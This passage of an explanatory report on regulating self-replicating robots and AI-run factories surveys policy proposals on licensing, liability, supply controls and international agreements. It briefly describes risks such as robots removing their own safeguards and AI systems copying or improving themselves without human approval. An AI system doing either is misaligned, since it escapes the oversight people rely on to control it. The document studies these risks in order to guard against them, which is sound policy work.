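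The US Congress came close to ordering a study of self-replicating machines in 2003. On 7 May, the House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill, H.R. 766. The bill called for a review, within six years, of whether developing nanotechnology safely required standards or guidelines, including for "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into nature. Freitas and Merkle report that the Foresight Guidelines influenced the wording, after the Foresight Institute's president, Christine Peterson, testified to the House Science Committee.

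The final law called only for a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible. Researchers had already demonstrated self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without necessarily being able to copy a machine. The law scholar Glenn Reynolds compared the request to a study of whether computer chips were feasible. The National Academy of Sciences interpreted the request more broadly and examined Drexler's proposals, but its task was to judge what was possible, not to recommend rules for replicators. Even the House version would have produced only a study, and would have left out large robots.

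### Proposals for robots run by general AI

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND, worry mainly that someone could hijack millions of capable robots. They do not discuss robots that copy themselves, but several of their sample policies would affect them:

- General AI could not create or download the control software for a robot unless a person directly authorised and supervised it. Every new robot needs such software, so this would in effect require human approval for copying.
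- Robots could receive software updates only while plugged in at authorised charging stations. This would be practical in a warehouse but not on an asteroid.
- Governments could ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. A similar ban could cover factories that build robots from start to finish without people.
- Designers would have to justify every capability beyond what a robot's task requires.

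The last of these conflicts with self-repair. A robot that can repair itself needs hands, sensors and computing power that its ordinary job may not require, and the same equipment could help it build a copy of itself. Vermeer and colleagues argue that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They would therefore base most restrictions on where a robot works, and they acknowledge that limiting its abilities also limits its economic value.

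Perlo and colleagues propose that governments require robots to pass safety tests before use and come with documents stating how their makers trained them and where they may operate. Robots could also carry recorders like those in aircraft. Their most useful suggestion for self-copying machines is to define who is liable for autonomous robots, using roles similar to one in a British law of 2024. That law requires each self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the vehicle drives.

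Such a rule could settle who answers for an unplanned copy by making whoever was responsible for the parent robot responsible for all its descendants until another party formally took over. The idea would not be strange to lawyers, since the owner of a cow generally owns her calf even if the calf was unplanned. The rule would fail if the responsible company went bankrupt, which is a good reason to add compulsory insurance.

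Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory to test the safety of physical AI, come closest to addressing self-repair and self-replication. They warn that a robot with access to its own hardware could remove its safeguards, and that robots might eventually build and maintain copies of themselves. They argue that existing standards deal mainly with collisions, and point out that shutting down a fleet could require people to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. They do not yet propose a rule on copying, and say that the field is still working out which questions to ask.

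In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Their proposed rule also covers creating new AI systems with similar or greater abilities. They had software in mind, but a robot that installed its own AI in a newly built robot would also be copying an AI system. One approval could cover a whole production run, so an ordinary factory could comply with little difficulty.

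The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, Reason reported in November. Banning superintelligence would not be enough to prevent self-copying factories, because much less capable software might be able to run them.

### When should oversight begin?

A licensing rule would need a threshold. The degree of closure is an obvious candidate, but its value depends on whether regulators measure it by mass or by number of parts. If they set a limit by mass, a company could stay below it by buying its girders, even if it made all its own chips. Vermeer and colleagues expect some robot makers to comply with the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose.

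The doubling time matters because governments act slowly. The EU adopted the Machinery Regulation in June 2023 and will apply it from January 2027. A population of machines that doubled every year would grow about twelvefold in that time. Inspectors who visited a self-replicating factory once a year would find at most about twice as many machines as before, which is manageable. If the machines doubled every month, inspectors could find about 4,000 times as many. But a new factory has no growth record, so its owner would have to estimate the doubling time before anyone could check it.

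Operation without people is easier to observe but also easier to disguise, since an owner could employ one caretaker who did nothing. Regulators would need to know whether production would stop if the workers left.

A better threshold might combine all of these in one score, the number of times the system could double without deliveries or staff. Today's humanoid factories would probably score well below one, because they would soon run out of motors or chips. A factory with a two-year store of parts and a doubling time of one year would score two if it needed no workers. The score would depend on stocks as well as technology, so inspectors would have to count what was in the warehouse. Regulators could, for instance, require a licence above a score of one and stronger safeguards as the score rose.

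### What could governments withhold?

Governments could also control the supplies that self-copying machines need.

| Supply | Why control could work | How a builder might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | They are very hard to make, and few companies produce the most advanced ones | Stockpile them or use older types |
| Strong magnets | China makes most of the world's supply | Use bulkier motors without permanent magnets |
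| Motors | Almost every robot needs them | Buy from one of many makers, or build them |
| Energy | Large power connections are hard to hide | Generate solar power on site |
| Land | Satellites can see large factories, and builders usually need permission | Move to a country that allows them |

Chips look like the best part to restrict, because they would probably be among the last parts a self-copying factory became able to make. Restricting them would also leave existing robots working. However, it would affect a huge number of harmless products unless governments tracked only certain types of chip, and a robot may not need the most advanced ones.

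China's restrictions on magnet exports show how such control can work. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them, and Musk said this had affected Tesla's Optimus robot. China did this for trade and security reasons, not to limit self-copying machines. The restrictions also encouraged other countries to develop their own supplies, which would weaken the same control in future.

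Energy and land use would be more useful for detecting a self-copying industry than for restricting its growth. Growth at the rates Binder describes would require vast building sites and power stations. Neither energy nor land use would help much in space, where sunlight is freely available and construction doesn't require a building permit.

### Would competition defeat restraint?

Binder argues that no single government could hold back an automated economy for long. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to neighbouring states. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to give them up, any other country could still buy the technology or develop its own. Binder concludes that some country would accept the robots, because doing so would make it much richer within a few years.

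An automated economy would also bring military gains, because it could make weapons without defence workers. A small country might then outproduce a much more populous one. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival.

That figure applies only once the automated economy is growing at full speed. In Binder's case where people reinvest half of all output, production doubles every 20 months, so a two-year lead would give the leader 2.3 times as much production as a rival. Growth would be slower still in the early years. In one of his models of the transition, electricity generation takes 4.3 years to double for the first time. At that average rate, a two-year lead would give the leader only about 1.4 times as much generation as a rival. Rivals would therefore have some time to negotiate before a lead became overwhelming, though each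 would also know that such a lead was coming.

Binder's demand for agreement among all countries may also be too strict. Only a few countries can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. If those countries agreed, they could slow everyone else for years without their consent. But this would work only until someone built a separate supply chain, which would earn them a fortune.

Past agreements give some grounds for hope. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five rival powers limited their battleships, which, like large factories, were expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. The treaty held for over a decade, until Japan withdrew and the naval arms race resumed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme after joining. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did much better. It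 phased out nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, helped by limits on trade with countries outside the agreement and by the arrival of affordable substitutes.

Vermeer and colleagues are doubtful about bans on robots because governments would have to agree that the danger outweighed the benefits and then inspect enormous numbers of machines. Inspecting factories would be easier, since there are far fewer of them. Reaching agreement would be harder than inspection because no country could be sure that its rivals would keep to a limit on growth, and the harm from being wrong would increase each time the robots doubled in number.

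The competition argument is much weaker against limits on the kinds of machines countries build. A factory can expand quickly even if its robots cannot copy themselves outside it, as Drexler and Phoenix argued for molecular manufacturing. A country that banned robots that can sustain themselves on natural resources, or required a human signature for each production run, would lose very little output. Its rivals would gain almost nothing by refusing to do the same, unless they wanted such machines as weapons. Governments could therefore agree on these limits before they settle how fast the factories should grow.

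Binder's argument also gives citizens a reason to want restraint in their own country. Governments have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, and he expects full automation to remove that need, leaving citizens with less influence over their rulers. Voters who foresaw this might demand limits even if their country fell behind others as a result. They would have the most leverage while the factories still needed workers.
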